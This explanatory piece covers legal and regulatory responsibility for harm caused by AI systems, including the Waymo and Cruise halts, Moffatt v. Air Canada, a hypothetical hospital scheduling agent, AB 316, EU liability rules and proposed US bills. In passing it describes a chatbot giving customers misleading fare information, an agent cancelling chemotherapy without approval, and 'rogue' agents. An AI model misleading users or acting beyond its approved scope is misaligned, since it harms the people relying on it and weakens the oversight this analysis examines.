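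Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. With no driver and no victim, nobody has looked for an individual to blame, and the company has had to answer for its software. Elish's crumple zone requires a person close enough to the machine to take the blame. A driverless car has no such person inside, though a company could still blame someone elsewhere, such as a remote operator.

### What the halt may cost

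Halting driverless cars can also lead to injuries. In Waymo's own published comparisons, its cars have been in roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At that rate, if human drivers took over trips on which Waymo's cars would have had 20 injury crashes, they would have about 100.

The freeway order probably does much less harm. The figure comes from Waymo and combines all kinds of road. Waymo's freeway service was available in only some of its cities, so the figure is weak evidence about freeways and even weaker evidence about construction zones. Some passengers will take a slower Waymo ride on city streets instead.

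A fault can also keep recurring in one situation even when the average is low. Road workers on foot, who had not chosen to ride in a driverless car, were most at risk from this fault. A single car entering a work zone unsafely could injure several of them.

The DMV's order looks reasonable on this evidence because it is narrow. It took the cars off the roads where the fault had appeared but allowed Waymo to continue its city service, where it has a strong record. Suspending the whole permit would have been much harder to justify. The same reasoning applies at the hospital, where the engineer could propose that the agent stop cancelling oncology appointments but keep filling empty slots in other clinics.

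### What the DMV had that employees lacked

| | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the driver's seat | Backup driver | None | None |
| Who took the blame | The driver, in the criminal courts; investigators also faulted Uber and Arizona | The company and its leaders | The company |
| Who ordered a halt | Uber, the next day; Arizona's governor, eight days after the crash | The DMV, 22 days after the crash | The DMV; Waymo extended it to other states |
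| What had to happen first | A death | A severe injury and an incomplete account | Repeated entries into work zones |

Miller had to persuade executives that the tests were dangerous, and the cars would keep running until he did. The permit puts the burden of proof on the company instead. Under the DMV's order, Waymo's cars stay off freeways until it shows that they are safe there. The hospital engineer is in Miller's position, because the agent goes live on Friday unless she convinces somebody that it is unsafe.

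The DMV can also demand records. California requires companies testing with a backup driver to report crashes and to count each year how often the driver or the system ended self-driving mode. When Cruise tried to settle separate proceedings with the state's utilities regulator, a judge ordered it to attach the law firm's report, as Cruise (2024) acknowledged in a filing. Records can mislead, however. The NTSB cites criticism that counting those disengagements rewards a developer for keeping its cars in self-driving mode when they should hand over control, much as a usage quota rewards padding.

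Cruise could not fire anyone at the DMV, but officials do face other pressures, and some have little interest in regulating. Arizona's oversight bodies had collected no safety information from self-driving companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The committee in charge saw no need for further action as long as companies obeyed the governor's order and existing law. In November 2019, more than a year and a half after Herzberg's death, another company could still have tested there exactly as Uber had.

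Employees knew about safety problems before regulators did. Miller knew about the pattern of accidents before anyone died, and Cruise staff knew about the dragging while officials were still hearing an incomplete account. If Arizona had had a permit office, Miller could have sent it his email too, and an official could at least have asked to see the logs. Since the crash, Uber has let any employee in the unit report a concern and ask for testing to be suspended. This falls short of stop authority because managers can still refuse.

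Most workplace AI needs no permit, so regulators have none to withdraw. A state health department licenses hospitals, but it is unlikely to threaten a whole hospital's licence over its scheduling software. The DMV could single out freeways because it had approved driverless cars specifically.

Requiring a permit for every AI agent in every office, even a chatbot, would be far too slow. After the Tempe crash, Pennsylvania tried a lighter approach, inviting companies to apply for a testing permit without requiring one. All six companies testing there applied, because the permit served as a mark of the state's approval. Hospitals might want a similar mark for agents that change patients' appointments, but a voluntary scheme would give the state no power over a hospital that never applied.

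## Who pays when an AI system causes loss

A hospital doesn't need a permit to run a scheduling agent, but it may owe money to a patient the agent harms. That depends on what the patient can prove and against whom. The best-known ruling on an AI tool's mistake involved a much smaller loss, part of the price of two flights for a family funeral.

### A chatbot's promise at Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Before flying from Vancouver, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that travellers could claim the lower fare after their trip, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page saying that the airline does not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt paid full fare both ways, applied within a week, and spent about three months asking for the difference. An Air Canada representative admitted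 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

Moffatt then took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers because the chatbot was part of its website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

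Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's summary of an argument Air Canada barely made, though many later accounts attribute the phrase to the airline.

The ruling binds no court. Steve Hedley, an Irish law academic, told a mailing list for lawyers that it was a low-level decision and that the tribunal had analysed the problem "only rather superficially" (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada sent an employee to argue the case, disclosed nothing about how the chatbot worked, and failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. A better defence would probably still have failed, because the airline's argument would also have excused it from liability for its human staff's mistakes.

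Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate and that relying on the chatbot's answer was reasonable, so Rivers's ruling does not mean a company must pay whenever its chatbot is wrong. Carelessness was easy to prove because the airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.

### What the patient can recover from the hospital

Suppose the hospital lets the scheduling agent run without approval. The agent cancels a chemotherapy session, nobody notices for three weeks, and the patient's cancer spreads. He can't sue the agent, which is not a legal person and has no money, so he has to show that somebody was careless.

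If the engineer, the manager or a clerk was careless, the hospital owes the damages under vicarious liability, which makes an employer legally responsible for harm its employees cause in the course of their work. The patient can also argue that the hospital itself was careless, for instance because it ran the agent on live records without a trial. Either way, he must prove that the missed treatment made his condition worse, which is often difficult with cancer.

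The patient may also be unable to prove carelessness. If the hospital had tested the agent for a month, found that it left fewer errors uncaught than the clerks did, and set an alert for oncology appointments, a court might well decide that the hospital had taken reasonable care. The patient would then bear the whole loss, although he had no say in the decision to use the agent.

He also needs records. NSPE's magazine describes a 2023 near miss at a Queensland coal mine whose driverless trucks had lost contact with their central system. An excavator operator got out of his cab during the outage. As he was climbing back in, the link returned, and a truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt, but Steve Yates, the engineer who wrote the article, asks whether anyone could have reconstructed the truck's decisions from verifiable evidence. The patient's lawyer would have the same problem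 at the hospital. Without a log, she might not be able to show whether a clerk or the agent cancelled the appointment, let alone why.

### What the engineer stands to lose

The patient could also sue the engineer, because employees are liable for their own negligence. Patients seldom do, since the hospital has more money and usually insurance. In theory, the hospital could pay the patient and then recover the money from the engineer. Britain's highest court allowed an employer to recover money from a careless lorry driver this way in 1957, but insurers later agreed not to make such claims unless the employee had colluded or deliberately done wrong.

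California instead requires employers to cover what employees necessarily lose by doing their jobs or obeying directions, including unlawful directions unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 2802*). According to the employment law firm Littler, a California appeals court explained that a duty to indemnify generally includes paying the employee's defence costs if someone sues her, but the court did not extend this to a company's suit against its own employee. Employers must also cover employees' losses caused by the employer's own lack of ordinary care (Counsel Stack, *California § 2800*).

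Section 2802's exception for orders that an employee believes are unlawful could apply to an engineer who objects and then obeys. California gives a written report the most protection if it names a law that she reasonably thinks the plan breaks. But if she names one and grants the agent access anyway, the hospital could use the report as evidence that she believed the order was unlawful and refuse to cover her losses. She could still rely on Section 2800, which has no such exception, if she can prove that the hospital was careless. An engineer who warns only that the plan is dangerous can still rely on both sections. So in California, an engineer who calls an order illegal has a financial reason to refuse it.

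If a hospital engineer gives an AI agent a log-in on her manager's orders and the agent harms a patient, she is far more likely to lose her job than to pay damages. Under at-will employment, the hospital can dismiss her without showing that she was at fault, even if its insurer pays the patient in full. In *Principles of Responsible Work*, three software-testing consultants, Bach, Bach and Bolton (2026), argue that whoever operates an AI agent is always responsible for its behaviour, even when not watching it. They add that the operator must have the power to reject or repair the agent's work, or she becomes a scapegoat. The engineer acting on orders doesn't have that power, so by their reasoning her manager should share the responsibility.

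Bach and colleagues also explain why employers and employees can easily blame each other. Using AI responsibly takes time, but AI seems productive only if it saves time, so employers end up rewarding careless use. After a failure, the manager can say the employee did bad work, and the employee can say the manager rushed her. If the employer set a usage quota and left no time for checking, the employee has the better argument.

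A licensed engineer who seals a design runs more risk than the hospital engineer, because most American courts have declined to recognise malpractice claims against programmers. If a contractor had built from the defective plans in NSPE's case about Engineer A, anyone injured could have sued Engineer A personally for professional negligence. In most states an engineer can't avoid that liability by working through a company, and the licensing board could also revoke the licence. A licensed engineer who warns in writing and then seals the plans is in the worst position, because the warning proves that she knew about the danger.

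### What the vendor owes

The hospital will probably want the company that sold it the agent to share the cost, but their contract may prevent that. Bach and colleagues say OpenAI's services agreement contains a "maximal disclaimer", under which customers essentially use the product at their own risk. Software vendors also commonly cap what they owe a business customer at about a year's fees. If the hospital paid $60,000 a year for the agent and settled with the patient for $2 million, a vendor with such a cap would owe it at most $60,000, or 3% of the settlement.

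The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract. He can sue the vendor directly if he has legal grounds. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, which matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it wasn't careless. The vendor would also argue that the hospital chose to let the agent cancel appointments without approval.

The deployer therefore often bears most of the cost, even though the developer usually knows more about how the agent fails. Some proposals would change this:

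- A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto its business customers. It would also make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, so that the patient could collect the full amount from any one of them.
- The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. But if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer might have to pay in its place, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A hospital that bought its agent from a small foreign company could then owe the vendor's share as well as its own.

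### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred the defence that Air Canada seemed to be attempting. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The Assembly gave the bill final approval by 78 votes to none (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). Its supporters included the California Nurses Association.

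The legislature acted pre-emptively. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant who had won with this defence, and cited Moffatt's case as one where a company had tried it. TechNet, a technology lobby, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that judges might read the bill as excluding all evidence about the AI, including evidence about what caused the harm or who else was at fault. The final text addresses this objection by letting defendants raise causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

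The change is therefore fairly modest. The patient must still prove his case. The hospital can no longer argue that the agent acted alone, but it can make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. It might say, for example, that nobody could have expected an agent to cancel chemotherapy because an ambulance booking had failed. The best evidence against that would be a dated memo in which the engineer predicted it.

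### Product liability and oversight in Europe

The European Union has gone further for physical injuries. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. Manufacturers cannot contract out of this liability to injured people, a rule that Bach and colleagues contrast with OpenAI's disclaimer.

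For a patient in a European hospital, the directive could make the vendor the easiest party to sue. The hospital counts as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the agent. Otherwise, the patient would have to sue it under national law, usually by proving fault. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and some lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money.

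A second proposed directive, on AI liability, would have made it easier to prove fault in court, including against companies that deploy AI, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gap left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation. The think tank CEPA warns that national decisions will shape European liability more than EU rules do, and that many victims will have weak redress in practice.

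The AI Act regulates the hospital's conduct but doesn't compensate patients. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Under the act, they should be able to override the system's output, decide not to use the system, or stop it, so the act comes close to requiring employers to give someone stop authority. A clerk who must approve 300 cancellations a day and can't pause the agent would hardly qualify.

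Under the act, that duty was originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but this year EU lawmakers moved to postpone it to December 2027. It also might not cover the scheduling agent, which may not count as high-risk. If it does apply, a regulator can fine a deployer that breaches it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A patient could also cite the breach in his own claim as evidence of carelessness.

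### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law on who pays for harm that AI causes. Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that existing law does too little to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do. In October, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The same month, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

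The SAFE AI Act has the most ambitious liability clause. House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The sponsors describe the bill as a minimum that states could exceed (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so AB 316 could presumably stay in force. Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it passed.

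If the hospital's agent ran on a frontier model, the patient would probably count as a third party. The developer could still argue that the cancellation was not "unintended", because the hospital had told the agent to cancel appointments and it had only cancelled the wrong one.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would reduce developers' liability for the largest disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that a developer would qualify for this protection only if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A written warning that managers ignored would be strong evidence of recklessness, so an employee's written objection would still carry some legal weight under the bill.

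### Does liability make employers listen?

The prospect of paying damages may not make employers take objections seriously, though many people hope it will. Suppose the hospital would have to spend $150,000 a year to have clerks approve every cancellation. Its lawyers estimate that without approval, it has a 5% chance each year of losing a $1 million claim, an expected cost of $50,000 a year. If it considered only money, the hospital would let the agent run unsupervised.

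Now suppose the engineer sends the manager a memo with her trial results. A patient's lawyer who obtained it could much more easily prove that the hospital knew about the danger, and a jury might add punitive damages. If the hospital's lawyers now put the risk at 8% and the cost at $4 million, the expected cost rises to $320,000. Without refusing anything, the engineer has changed the decision by making approval the cheaper option.

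But the hospital could also get back to $50,000 by making sure nobody writes such memos. A manager can ask staff to raise safety concerns only by phone, or let it be known that people who email them are not team players. The agent is then as dangerous as before, and the threat of liability has made the danger harder to discover.

The law limits this only partly. Once an employer expects a lawsuit, it must keep the relevant documents, and a court may assume that anything the employer destroyed would have hurt its case. Even in Moffatt's small claim, Rivers assumed that Air Canada would have produced evidence about the bereavement fare if that evidence had helped it. But a court can't draw that conclusion from a conversation nobody recorded. Laws against retaliation protect engineers who put their concerns in writing, but they can't make more cautious colleagues do the same.

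Keeping records can also help an employer. Yates advises engineers to put their assessment of an AI system's risks in the project file because the file is evidence in a lawsuit that somebody did the analysis. A hospital that received the engineer's memo, ran a trial and wrote down why it went ahead would have a decent defence even if the agent later failed. An unanswered memo hurts the hospital most, so a well-advised hospital would answer the engineer instead of silencing her.

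Two earlier cases suggest that this advice often isn't followed, or comes too late. Uber had Robbie Miller's warning email before Elaine Herzberg died. It settled with her family within two weeks on confidential terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the email affected the amount. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives before the Hugging Face attack, and those warnings could help California's attorney general prove that the attack was foreseeable. These cases are a biased sample, however, because a warning that leads a company to fix a problem rarely makes the news.

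Liability also falls on the wrong party. If the hospital pays the patient three years later, the manager who ordered the launch may have moved to another job with a good review for delivering it on time. Undetected errors, which worry the engineer most, are also among the least likely to lead to a claim, because a patient who misses an appointment may never learn that an agent cancelled it.

The SAFE AI Act would move liability to developers, which would give OpenAI more reason to listen to its own safety researchers. But it could give the hospital less reason to listen to its engineer, since the vendor might end up paying for some of the agent's mistakes. Joint liability, as in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, would avoid this by keeping both the vendor and the hospital liable.

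Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability after the harm "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" for developers of the most advanced models. Society relies heavily on those companies to discover the risks, and a company that looks hard for them may create evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan wants regulation in advance, with government or neutral experts able to check that developers are investigating properly. The hospital's calculation supports this criticism of liability, although a scheduling agent is simple enough for the hospital to test without a regulator.

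A federal law of 2005 reduces American hospitals' incentive to keep warnings off paper. Reports that a hospital prepares for an approved patient-safety organisation are generally confidential, and patients' lawyers can't use them in court. Staff can therefore describe dangers frankly, but their reports put much less financial pressure on the hospital. The privilege doesn't cover records that exist separately from that system, so an engineer who wants her warning to add to that pressure can also send it to her manager as an ordinary memo.
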